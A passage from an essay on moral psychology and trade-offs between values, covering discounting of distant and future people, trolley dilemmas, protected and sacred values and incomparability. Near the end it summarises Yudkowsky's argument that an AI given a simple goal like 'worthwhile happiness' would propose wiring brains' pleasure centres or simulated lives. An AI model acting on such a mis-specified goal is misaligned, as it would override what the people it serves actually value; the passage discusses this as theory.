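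This is evidence about shared nationality, not distance. An American in Seattle who favours compatriots would put someone in Miami, more than 4,000 kilometres away, ahead of someone in Vancouver, about 200 kilometres away. Singer's argument about geography would not change her mind, because she could agree that distance is irrelevant and still think she owes more to her fellow citizens.

#### People who do not exist yet

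Distance in time raises a similar problem. People often prefer money now to money later, and the value they place on it also falls along a hyperbola as the delay grows. The usual experiments on delay involve people's own money, so they don't show whether concern for future people fades in the same way. Someone who would rather have $50 today than $75 next year is impatient about her own spending, which implies nothing about how much she cares about a child born in 2150.

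Someone who puts little weight on future people may also be responding to social distance, since she will never meet them and knows nothing about them. If so, her concern should fall across the generations she can picture, such as her children and grandchildren, and then level off. A stranger born in 200 years would count for as much as one born in 100 years. If she instead cares less about people just because they live later, her concern should keep falling. At a constant rate of 3 percent a year, welfare 100 years from now would count for about 1/19 as much as the same welfare today, and welfare 200 years from now for about 1/370 as much.

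A good experiment would therefore compare strangers at two future dates, keeping their needs and the chance of reaching them the same. Comparing living people with future people would mix the effect of time with the effects of social distance and of doubts about whether help would arrive. A person who leaves nothing to the twenty-third century may think its inhabitants will be richer than she is, or that someone else will spend the money first, and a utilitarian could leave nothing for the same reasons.

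### Numbers and names

Smith's man sleeps through a hundred million deaths, and presumably he would also have slept through one million. Psychologists call people scope insensitive when their concern barely rises with the number of people affected. Some argue for a stronger effect, in which people give less as the number of victims grows, because a group doesn't hold their attention the way a single victim does.

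Kogut and Ritov tested this in 2005 with 120 participants, who read about either one sick child or eight who needed a costly drug to survive, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details had a clear effect alone, but the combination did, and naming a victim had the strongest appeal when there was only one child.

A much larger repetition of the experiment, with 1,835 American adults, did not reproduce this result. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give towards the $500,000 needed for the drug. Neither the number of children nor their names and pictures clearly changed how much people offered, either separately or together.

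The failed replication counts against the claim that people favour a single victim, but it is still evidence of scope insensitivity. The drug cost the same in both versions, so each dollar did eight times as much good when there were eight children. Even the person dividing 100 hours, who favours her family heavily, would increase her time for strangers from about 6 hours to 33 if each hour did them eight times as much good.

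The study's design may be part of the problem, because each participant read about either one child or eight and could not compare the two. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge whether $3 is generous for eight sick children. Participants may also have treated a gift of at most $5 towards a bill of $500,000 as a gesture of sympathy. People who ignore numbers in such a survey might still choose to save eight children over one if they saw both options together, just as Bartels's participants paid more attention to total harm when they judged policies side by side.

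#### The identifiable victim

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested the older claim that people give more to particular victims than to anonymous ones. In their laboratory experiment, some participants lost money and others could compensate them. People were more willing to compensate the losers after chance had determined who they were than before, although they learned nothing about them in either case. The total loss was no greater once the losers had been determined, so concern for total welfare alone would not explain the difference.

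In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tried to correct the bias towards identifiable victims by teaching people about it. People who learned about it gave less to identifiable victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell. If this is right, thinking carefully about a bias can remove sympathy without creating any wider concern. It would also support Smith's view that noticing that sympathy is uneven is not enough to make it impartial.

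However, the basic effect has not held up well. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving more. One of the largest experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the collection, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002. They also tried to replicate the 2007 work. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's responses.

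These failures mainly concern victims with names, faces and stories, and don't directly test Small and Loewenstein's result about victims whom chance has already picked, which needs its own large replication. But they weaken the popular explanation that people give so little to distant strangers because charities present them as statistics. If a name and a photograph hardly change what people give, their absence can't explain much of the difference between how people respond to a child drowning in a pond and to a distant famine.

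### From stated support to sacrifice

People can look much more impartial in surveys than in their spending. In Cappelen and colleagues' survey, about 26 percent of respondents split the money equally in every question. Another 17 percent gave the stranger 20 percent or less across the questions. The average share for strangers ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia, and people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial. People who divided the money more equally were more likely to want their governments to focus on poverty around the world rather than at home.

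The respondents gave up nothing of their own. The two recipients had the same standard of living, so a dollar would do each about the same good, and dividing the money equally did not reduce the total benefit. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much more good a dollar would have to do a stranger before someone favoured the stranger over a cousin. Cappelen and colleagues did find that people who shared more with strangers were more likely to report having recently helped one. This is some evidence that the answers relate to how people behave, though the help was self-reported and may have been as minor as giving directions.

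Locey and colleagues tested whether real money changes social discounting. They gave 20 students real choices about $30 and another 20 the same choices with imaginary money, then excluded one student from each group for erratic answers. The real-money group discounted slightly faster, with a *k* of 0.065 compared with 0.052. The fitted curves imply that students would give up about $13 of real money or $15 of imaginary money for the twentieth person on the list. Locey and colleagues calculated that they would need more than 1,400 students per group for such a small difference to be statistically significant.

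Locey's experiment found only a small difference between hypothetical and real giving, in contrast to the large gap between words and deeds in FeldmanHall's shock experiment. This seems encouraging for hypothetical questions, but it doesn't show that surveys about global poverty predict donations. Locey's students were giving to people they knew, and the experimenters sent each gift with a note naming the giver. The students with real money could therefore expect thanks, which would have made up for some of the cost of giving, whereas people who give anonymously to someone in another country can't.

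Someone who would not donate alone can also be sincere in supporting a policy. Suppose a woman gives her own welfare a weight of 1, a fellow citizen's a weight of 0.02 and a distant stranger's a weight of 0.005, and £1 does 100 times as much good for the stranger as for anyone in her country. If she donates £5, she loses 5 units of welfare and strangers gain 500, which count for only 2.5 in her ranking, so she keeps the money. But she would vote for a tax that takes £5 from her and from each of her 50 million fellow citizens. Each fellow citizen's loss counts for 0.1 and gives strangers a gain that counts for 2.5, so the total gain far outweighs the losses, including her own.

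She is being consistent, and honest with the pollster, because in the vote most of the money comes from people whose welfare she also discounts. Majority support for spending on poor countries would therefore be compatible with very small private donations, and wouldn't show that voters value a foreigner's welfare as much as their own.

Singer reported that in 1971 keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, and that donors had so far given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing the Concorde airliner had already passed £275 million. Singer concluded that the government valued a supersonic aircraft more than thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. That doesn't quite follow, because total spending on two projects doesn't reveal what the government would have given up to save one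 more life. But the figures do show how little the refugees' needs influenced the budget.

Singer thought that people could give much more if those around them did. He wrote that a proposal to give away half of one's income sounds absurd in a society that admires a rich man for giving away 5 percent. Giving What We Can, which his essay inspired, says that 11,189 people have taken its 10 percent pledge. Those who pledged show that some people will make a lasting sacrifice for distant strangers, but because they volunteered, we can't tell from them how many others would do the same.

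### Weaker concern or special obligations?

Two accounts of motivation could explain why people favour those close to them. In the first, a person has one concern for welfare, which weakens with distance. Adam Smith compared self-love to visual perspective. From the window where he wrote, a landscape of woods and mountains looked smaller than his room, and he could compare their real sizes only by imagining that he saw both from somewhere else. He thought we learn to correct for our own interests in the same way, by looking at them as a third person would.

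On the second account, obligations to family, friends or country are separate values. A mother might care about a stranger's child as much as a person can, and still think she owes her own child something extra.

On the first account, only closeness matters, so a cousin and a friend who feel equally close should receive equal amounts. But Liu and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which relatives received more than their closeness would predict. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* describes an experiment in which both Japanese and American participants discounted less when sharing money with groups of relatives than with groups of strangers.

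In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, 51 French and 51 Chinese students divided money with people from their own lives, and the experimenters paid out a tenth of the amounts from one randomly chosen decision. The Chinese students were more generous than the French to family members, but not to anyone else, which is hard to explain by a general difference in how fast concern fades with distance. But Tiokhin and colleagues found no clear effect of genetic relatedness in any of their three groups once they accounted for closeness and need.

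Even a reliable preference for relatives would not settle whether people maximise one utility function, because that function could give relatives a higher weight. A parent might, for example, count her daughter's welfare 40 times as heavily as a stranger's. To find out whether she also recognises a separate obligation to her daughter, we could multiply everything at stake by the same factor and see whether her choice changes.

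Without her promise, the parent would send the money abroad, and she would do the same if both benefits were ten times larger, because both scores would grow in proportion. With the promise, she buys the lessons. But if both benefits were ten times larger, she would send the money abroad, because the promise would still add only 100 and the treatment would score 2,500 to the lessons' 2,100. A fixed obligation can therefore lose its influence as the stakes rise, while a weight on her daughter's welfare has the same proportional effect at any scale.

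The same test works for the square-root formula in the 100-hour example, where making every benefit ten times larger multiplies every score by √10, so their ranking stays the same. Some other curved functions would let the choice change without any separate obligation, so a researcher would have to measure how quickly extra benefits lose value before drawing a conclusion. Liu and colleagues varied the amount their students could share only between €80 and €120, which is too narrow a range to measure this.

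Smith thought that a man who felt no more for the death of his own father or son than for that of another man's would seem neither a good son nor a good father. He added that people easily forgive a parent who is too fond of his children but detest one who feels nothing for them. If favouring one's family were only an error of perspective, like thinking a mountain smaller than a room, we might expect people to admire anyone who overcame it.

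A defender of the first account can reply that such judgments partly reflect what people want from a friend or relative. A father who feels nothing for his son is unlikely to be loyal to anyone else, and people have good reason to avoid him whether or not he has broken a special obligation. Singer would add that people's judgments don't show that his conclusion about duty is wrong.

Smith's remarks on parents contain a better argument for separate obligations. He pointed out that the Ten Commandments tell people to honour their parents but don't tell them to love their children. He thought this was because parents already love their children enough, while children's affection for their parents is usually weaker and needs a rule to support it. If a son feels little affection for his father one day but looks after him because he thinks he owes it to him, his weakened concern for his father's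 welfare doesn't explain his motive.

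## Moral rules and values that people refuse to trade

A son who looks after his father because he owes it to him is following a rule, but probably a flexible one. He would miss a visit to take an injured neighbour to hospital. But many people say there are things they would never do, whatever good would come of it. If they mean this literally, no trade-off rate can describe their choices, because no gain in other values would make up for any loss of the one they refuse to trade.

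### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, she can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death in its path. According to Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, a large majority of people approve of diverting the trolley, but only a small minority approve of pushing the man. Someone who either only counted lives or followed a blanket ban on killing would make the same choice in both cases.

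In Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a fast emotional response, while the thought of flipping a switch mostly does not, so slower reasoning about the number of lives can decide the switch case. Some evidence fits this theory well. People with damage to brain regions that process emotion approve of harmful sacrifices more often. People under time pressure or busy with another mental task approve of them less often, or take longer to do so.

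Greene and Cushman claim that reasoning can override the emotional alarm but can't produce a compromise with it. This is harder to defend, because people made many compromises in the war dilemma.

Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon concluded that people ordinarily judge an act wrong when it both breaks a rule and upsets them. Bartels describes their example of circumcising a baby. This is a physical harm done at close quarters, so it ought to provoke an emotional reaction, but people whose culture has no rule against it accept it. And if a girl disobeys her mother by breaking one teacup to save five others, people say that she broke a rule but not that she did anything immoral.

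People can also follow a rule without being able to state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) compared the principles behind people's judgments with the reasons they gave. People judged harm to be worse when someone caused it by acting, when it was a means to an end and not a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. Their explanations generally mentioned action and contact, but not whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Asking people to list their moral rules would therefore miss one that affects their judgments. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, accept that emotional intuition doesn't fully explain moral judgment, partly because people can give principled reasons for some of their judgments and change other judgments when asked to reason.

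### What a refusal to push can mean

Someone who won't push the man may be obeying a rule, but she may also care little about the five workers or prefer not to get involved. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski tried to separate some of these motives with a method called process dissociation. They added dilemmas in which the harm would outweigh the good, so that a person would have reason to refuse whether she was concerned about consequences or followed a rule against harm.

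The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. If she doesn't, she follows the rule against harm with probability *D* and otherwise accepts the harm. She therefore rejects harm with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* when it does little good, and with probability (1 − *U*)*D* when it does more good than bad. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *U*.

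| Person | Rejects harm that does little good | Rejects harm that does more good than bad | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Carl | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Ben and Carl would look equally utilitarian on an ordinary trolley questionnaire, because each accepts 80 percent of the sacrifices that do more good than harm. But Carl accepts nearly as many of the pointless ones. Ann cares about consequences as much as Ben does, but she refuses more often because the rule influences her more.

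*D* still mixes obedience to a rule with reluctance to act, since the harmful option in these dilemmas is always to act. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) examines a model by Gawronski and colleagues, called CNI (consequences, norms, inaction), that is meant to separate the two. The model needs extra dilemmas in which a rule requires action, such as stepping in to stop someone else from doing harm.

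Suppose a rule forbids an action, and a person doesn't act 86 percent of the time when acting would do more harm than good and 56 percent of the time when it would do more good than harm. The difference is the share of her answers that consequences determine, so *C* is 0.30. If the rule instead requires the action, and acting would do more good than harm, she doesn't act only 21 percent of the time. Reversing the rule therefore changes 35 percent of her answers (56 minus 21). That is half of the 70 percent that consequences don't determine, so *N* is 0.5. Neither consequences nor rules determine the remaining 35 percent. She doesn't act in 21 of those 35, so *I* is 0.6, a slight preference for doing nothing.

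Baron and Goodwin criticise the model, and there is reason for caution because its estimates assume that participants interpret each dilemma as its designers intended. If a woman refuses to push the man because she doubts that his body would stop the trolley, the model classifies her as following a rule, even though she was thinking about consequences.

Both methods also assume that a single process settles each answer. A *C* of 0.3 describes someone who goes by consequences in 30 percent of her decisions, rather than someone who gives consequences 30 percent of the weight every time. A person who weighed everything in every dilemma would also get *C*, *N* and *I* scores, but we couldn't tell from them that she was weighing. The methods can show that the same answer can have different causes, but they can't show whether people balance their values or switch between them.

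#### Shocking real mice

In 2018 Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets gave people a trolley problem with live animals. Participants stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They believed the five were about to get a painful but harmless shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock. Eighty-four percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent who said they would when they only imagined the situation. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas about human lives did not predict whether they pressed.

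So people were less reluctant to harm real animals than hypothetical ones, at least for this choice. I would not conclude that many people would push a man off a bridge. Pressing a button is more like flipping the switch, and someone may hold a rule against killing people that does not cover briefly hurting mice. The result is stronger evidence against using trolley questionnaires to predict how people will behave.

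#### Two kinds of utilitarian answer

Utilitarianism can require people to harm some for the benefit of others and to make large sacrifices for strangers. Trolley problems test only the willingness to harm. In 2018, Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures agreement with both requirements. Four of its nine statements concern instrumental harm, for instance whether a government may use political oppression for a short time if that is the only way to secure people's happiness. The other five concern impartial beneficence, for instance whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency.

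A consistent utilitarian would score high on both impartial beneficence (willingness to help strangers) and instrumental harm (willingness to harm some people to save more), but in ordinary people the two scores are only weakly related. People who score higher on impartial beneficence tend to have more empathy, while those who score higher on instrumental harm tend to have less. Bartels and colleagues also report that people with little emotional concern for others make more utilitarian judgments in sacrificial dilemmas. Someone who would push a man off the footbridge may therefore be no more willing than anyone else to give money to strangers. A single score can't describe how utilitarian a person is, and researchers who use only trolley problems are measuring instrumental harm, which is less related to generosity than impartial beneficence is.

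### Values that people say nobody should trade

People also rule out actions other than killing. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca introduced that term for values that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. In later experiments, researchers asked people about actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and counted those who said an action was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" as having a protected value.

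Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values come from rules about actions rather than from the value of their consequences. This explains why people with a protected value for forests often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. It also explains why they say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor the trees.

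People who refuse to trade something they value sometimes let it come to more harm as a result. In one study, participants imagined that 20 species of fish above a dam would die out unless someone opened it, which would kill two species downstream. Those with a protected value for fish species, meaning one they refused to trade, were less willing to open the dam, and some would not have sacrificed even one species to save the 20. If they had treated the survival of species as an infinitely important result, they would have opened it. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values had a stronger tendency to object to harmful acts more than to harmful failures to act.

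However, the pattern depends on how researchers ask. *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that when experiments drew attention to the net benefits of each choice, people with protected values paid more attention to quantities than other people did. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that in another set of environmental scenarios, protected values went with a duty to act more often than with a ban on acting. People plausibly feel such a duty outside the laboratory too. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman describes Paul Jennings Hill, who believed that abortion was murder. Hill did not think his values only required him to take no part in it, and he killed a doctor and his bodyguard.

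### Are the refusals absolute?

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, examined whether people mean it when they refuse a trade-off "no matter how great the benefits". They were more interested in people's considered values than in their behaviour, since someone who sincerely values a species may still buy products that harm it and feel guilty about doing so.

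Researchers first interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, including cutting down an old-growth forest and supplying water through pipes that contained lead. On average, students said that 57 percent of the actions were never acceptable. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify each of these actions, they thought of one about half the time, but they took back only about 10 percent of their "never acceptable" answers.

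In a later experiment, some participants had to look for exceptions to their values on half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent for those items and stayed at about 46 percent for the rest. Some refusals therefore seem to come from not having looked for exceptions. In nearly a third of cases, though, people thought of an exception to a protected value and still called the action unacceptable whatever the benefits. They may have been using absolute words for a rule that they knew had exceptions.

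#### Small probabilities

If someone goes by expected utility and thinks no benefit could make up for an extinction, they should also think no benefit could make up for a small chance of one. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine being government officials deciding whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat. Its possible harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and its benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. The right-hand column covers people who had said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then.

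| Chance of harm | Approved, no protected value | Approved, protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

If someone who goes by expected utility approves a 1 in 10 million chance of an extinction in return for a guaranteed benefit, her choice implies that the extinction is at most 10 million times as bad as the benefit is good. She can still consider the extinction very bad, but not infinitely bad.

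She could reply that a chance of 1 in 10 million is effectively zero. Baron and Leshner tested this possibility in another experiment, which varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. If people with protected values had rounded tiny risks down to zero, the amount of harm should have made no difference to them. It did make a difference, and the size of its effect did not differ significantly between protected and unprotected values. Rounding down is also hard to defend as a policy, because an agency that took 10 million independent risks of this size would have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one extinction.

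The order of the questions also mattered. People approved of actions that violated their protected values 36 percent of the time when they rated the actions first, but 18 percent of the time when they stated their values first. They may have been trying to stay consistent after saying "never".

But more than half of the answers in the right-hand column of the table were refusals even at the lowest risk. Some of these people might have agreed at 1 in a billion, and others might have refused at any probability, but we can't distinguish the two groups from this experiment.

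#### Enormous stakes

Another way to test a refusal is to raise the benefit of breaking the rule. Bartels and colleagues report that in Nichols and Mallon's experiments, people set aside even rules backed by strong emotions when billions of lives were at stake. This suggests, but does not prove, that they were weighing lives all along and counted killing as very bad.

The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Bartels quotes, granted that it would be fanatical to refuse to kill one innocent person to save a whole nation. But he didn't think this made the wrongness of killing a matter of degree in less extreme cases. He saw catastrophes as a separate category, in which the usual judgments of right and wrong no longer apply.

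The two views make different predictions about the cases in between. If killing has a large but finite negative value for someone, her approval should depend on the size of the benefit even when it is small, and a smaller harm should need a smaller benefit to justify it. If her values are as Fried describes, she should refuse to kill one person to save five, fifty or five hundred, and change her mind somewhere near the number of deaths she would call a disaster. Neither a single question about billions of deaths nor an average over people with different thresholds can distinguish the two views.

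#### A rival protected value

If a person has to break one of two rules, the rules can't both be absolute. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine that they were president of the United States and had to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights laws. They compared choices between two protected programmes with choices between two unprotected ones, using the 32 people who had enough choices of both kinds.

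People resolved conflicts between protected programmes much as they resolved conflicts between unprotected ones. They put one programme first in 53 percent of the protected cases and 57 percent of the unprotected ones, and preferred to cut something from both in 35 and 45 percent. In about two thirds of the protected cases, they thought that cutting either programme to save the other would not be immoral. They called both cuts wrong in only 7 percent. But when the programmes were protected, they were about twice as likely to say that people could always avoid such choices (23 percent against 12 percent). A value may seem absolute partly because people believe it will never have to compete with another.

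When people can't avoid a conflict between values, they may change their values to fit their decision. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, asked 251 British participants to play the leader of a poor country deciding whether to approve a coal mine. Before and after reading the arguments, participants rated 14 claims, including claims about how many jobs the mine would create and whether the environment or human welfare should come first. Afterwards, the ratings of people who approved the mine and people who rejected it had moved further apart.

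In a second experiment with 600 students, the two sides moved apart even when nobody asked them for a decision until after the second set of ratings. They did not move apart when they read about the country without the trade-off, or about the history of pasta. Cushman and Greene (2011) similarly write that ordinary people, like philosophers, form their principles in a tug-of-war between intuitions and commitments. If this is right, a person's trade-off rate after a hard choice may partly result from making that choice.

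### When money makes an offer worse

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members must not compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off makes such a comparison, for instance by offering money for a vote or a child. In their experiments, people responded to these trade-offs with outrage and with acts that reaffirmed the value, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

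People can be judged badly for even considering such a trade. A mother who took a week to turn down an offer to buy her daughter would shock her friends. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of constitutive incommensurability. Part of being a parent or a friend is not putting a price on the relationship, so working out a price already damages it.

A choice between two sacred values is tragic but not taboo. Bartels and colleagues report that when a hospital administrator agonises over which of two dying children should get the only available organ, people are not outraged, whichever child he chooses. In *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, Cushman and Greene argue that dilemmas resist resolution because different mental processes give different answers to the same question. The administrator's dilemma is hard for this dual-process theory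 to explain, because he has the same reason to save each child, and presumably the same feelings about each.

Bartels and colleagues describe a field study of taboo trade-offs among Palestinians and Israeli settlers. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something sacred, such as land. They reacted with more outrage when the deal also included money, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years.

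Placing an enormous value on land can't explain this reaction, because the money would then bring the deal closer to being acceptable, or at worst make no difference. Instead, the money seems to have made people see a painful concession as a sale. A utility function could still describe these people if it treated "giving up land for peace" and "selling land" as different outcomes, and it is reasonable to care about that difference. But it could not add the value of the money to the value of everything else in the deal.

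The same sensitivity to meaning lets people accept trades that they would otherwise condemn. When Americans learned that large donors to Bill Clinton's campaign had spent nights in the White House, many were outraged, but less so if told that the stays were favours between friends. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concludes that people often go along with violations of sacred values once someone presents them as routine or tragic. With the same budget, an official who denies patients a treatment may avoid outrage by saying that the money will save other patients instead of saying that the hospital can't afford it.

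### Values that cannot be ranked

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, argued that some conflicts between values have no correct solution. He thought liberty, equality and mercy were all worth having for their own sakes, but that a gain in one could mean a loss in another. He saw no common measure we could always use to decide how much of each to choose. People and societies still have to choose, and they give up something valuable whichever option they take.

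Raz made the idea more precise by defining two options as incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has done much to develop.

Suppose a nurse can spend the next year either caring for her dying father or running a clinic abroad that will treat 2,000 patients. She knows both options well and doesn't think either is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better option. Treating 2,010 patients would clearly be better than treating 2,000, but she still doesn't think it would be better than caring for her father. If she is right about all of this, the original options were not equally good, and none of "better", "worse" and "equal" describes how they compare.

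#### Perhaps she is only uncertain

A critic could reply that one option is better and the nurse doesn't know which. Suppose she thinks the clinic could be anywhere from 100 units worse than staying at home to 100 units better, with every value equally likely. If ten more patients are worth one unit, adding them raises the chance that the clinic is better from 50 to 50.5 percent. She still wouldn't know which option is better, so she would give the same answer as she does now.

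I think this explains her judgment better than it explains her preference. On those numbers, the clinic's expected advantage was zero before the improvement and is one unit after it. If she goes by expected value, she should now choose the clinic, though with little confidence that it is better. People often choose between two routes to work this way. If the nurse still has no preference, her uncertainty can't consist of definite probabilities over a hidden ranking. She would have to be unsure even how likely the clinic is to be better, which is close to having incomplete preferences.

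If the nurse is uncertain, she should want more information, so she might ask her father what he wants or talk to people who have made the same choice. But if the options are incomparable, she could learn everything there is to know and still have no preference.

Chang thinks such options can still be compared. She proposes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with a clinic that would treat only one patient, with a mild cough. The nurse would easily rank working there below caring for her father, even though it offers the same kind of good as the larger clinic. The number of patients then grows one at a time, and Chang finds it hard to believe that a single extra patient could make two comparable options incomparable. A critic can answer that many small steps add up to a large one, as when a man loses his hair one strand at a time.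 Whether the options are on a par or incomparable matters less for a model of motivation, since either way a single utility function would have to impose a ranking that the nurse doesn't have.

#### Telling a gap from a high price

Refusing to trade is different from being unable to compare, though the two are easily confused. Someone who says "never, whatever the benefit" has compared the options and put one of them first, whereas the nurse hasn't put either first. The table shows how their answers should differ from those of someone who would trade, but only for a very large benefit, assuming that each person follows expected utility where she can.

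| What lies behind the answer | A tiny risk to the protected value | An enormous benefit | A small improvement to one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very high price | Accepts if the risk is small enough | Accepts if the benefit is large enough | Settles the choice if the options were equally good |
| Lexicographic priority | Refuses every time | Refuses every time | Settles nothing unless it affects the top value or breaks a tie |
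| Incomparable values | No preference in some cases | May accept if the benefit is far outside the range she can't rank | Leaves her without a preference |

On this test, the people who said "never" and then approved the risky wheat were willing to trade their value on good enough terms, or else held a rule with an unstated exception for remote risks. Those who refused every risk may have given the value lexicographic priority, but they may also have been willing to trade it on better terms than the experiment offered. Neither group provides evidence of incomparability, because participants could say only whether an action was acceptable, not whether they could compare the options.

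*Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* distinguishes people who are unable to trade one thing for another from people who are unwilling, and places those with protected values among the unwilling. It also cites research by Jane Beattie in which participants found it difficult to compare, say, a higher risk of cancer with a lower risk of osteoporosis, yet often made consistent and reliable judgments. A person can therefore feel unable to compare two things and still have a fairly stable trade-off rate.

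A good test for incomparability would give people time and full information, and let them answer that they have no preference. The researcher would then improve one option slightly, and later the other. Someone who values the options equally should then prefer whichever one had improved. Someone who finds them incomparable should still have no preference after either improvement, and should give the same answers a month later. If the researcher assigned them either option, they should also be unwilling to pay even a small amount to exchange it for the other.

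## Where many values come from and how the mind combines them

The nurse may find it hard to weigh her dying father against 2,000 patients because her concern for him and her concern for them are separate motives with separate origins. Evolutionary theorists have tried to explain why people would have several such motives. In their explanation, natural selection favours a single quantity, reproductive success, but produces people who mostly don't care about it.

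### Why evolution produced several motives

Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies than their rivals. Animals cannot work out which action will leave the most descendants, because the effects take years to appear and depend on too many other things. Instead, they evolved reactions to things they can detect. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls these reactions "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a dislike of bitter tastes can protect an animal from poisonous berries even if it knows nothing about poison. Each reaction sometimes fails, since some sweet fruit is poisonous too, and Heylighen argues that evolution dealt with the errors by adding more and more selectors.

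Social motives plausibly arose in the same way. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, *c* is the number the helper loses, and *r* is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). A gene that leads the helper to have one fewer child can therefore spread if the help gives a sister more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight.

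People help a sister in response to cues that usually went with kinship, such as growing up in the same household, not by calculating with this formula. They also come to love adopted children and step-siblings with whom they share no recent ancestors.

Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping people outside the family can also benefit the helper, if those people return the favour and the helper can avoid those who don't. He suggested that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to keep such exchanges going. Loyalty would have made someone a more valuable ally when groups competed. Heylighen traces the pursuit of wealth, power and status to the dominance hierarchies of social animals, in which the strongest get first claim on scarce food.

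Modern behaviour is good evidence against a general desire for reproductive success. If people had one, men would compete for the new opportunity to donate sperm, and few couples who could afford another child would use contraception. But people use contraception and still enjoy sex, and many put off having children to advance their careers. This is weaker evidence for separate motives for kin, exchange, coalitions and status, because a child who began with a few simple drives might learn loyalty and gratitude from the people around her.

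Heylighen also claims that this system never adds its verdicts up into a single utility function, because real decisions involve too many interacting variables for any brain or computer to score every possible outcome. He may be right about what brains calculate, but a person's choices can fit a utility function that she never calculates, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola. Consistency tests such as GARP check whether her choices do fit one.

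### Complexity of value

In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values, however people acquired them, have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that specifies them is long. He imagines someone writing an AI system that must do the right thing without learning anything more from humans. He argues that its utility function would have to contain a large amount of information, and that any simple goal would lead it to do things we would not accept.

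His example is a conversation in which someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person living in a simulated world. The human then objects that relationships should be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each answer adds something that the system could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

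The example shows that complexity is different from pluralism. Worthwhile happiness is one value, at least in name, so a monist like Mill could accept that describing it fully would take a very long description. The thesis is also compatible with the claim that people maximise a utility function, since it is about how long a description of that function would be.

A short rule that predicted people's considered judgments in a wide range of new situations would count against the thesis. The fitted rightness functions in the war dilemma have only two adjustable numbers each, but a full specification would be longer. It would have to include Guzmán and colleagues' prior decision that dead soldiers and dead civilians were what mattered, as well as the knowledge of what a civilian is, which they relied on participants to have. "Maximise total welfare" is also short because it leaves welfare undefined,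 and a definition would make it much longer.

The size of the human genome limits how much of this complexity can be innate. The genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and most of them have nothing to do with values. If human values need a much longer description than that, people must acquire most of the detail from experience. A simple learning process that produced human-like values from a rich upbringing would show that the starting point is simple, but the resulting values could still be complex.

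### Three lists of values

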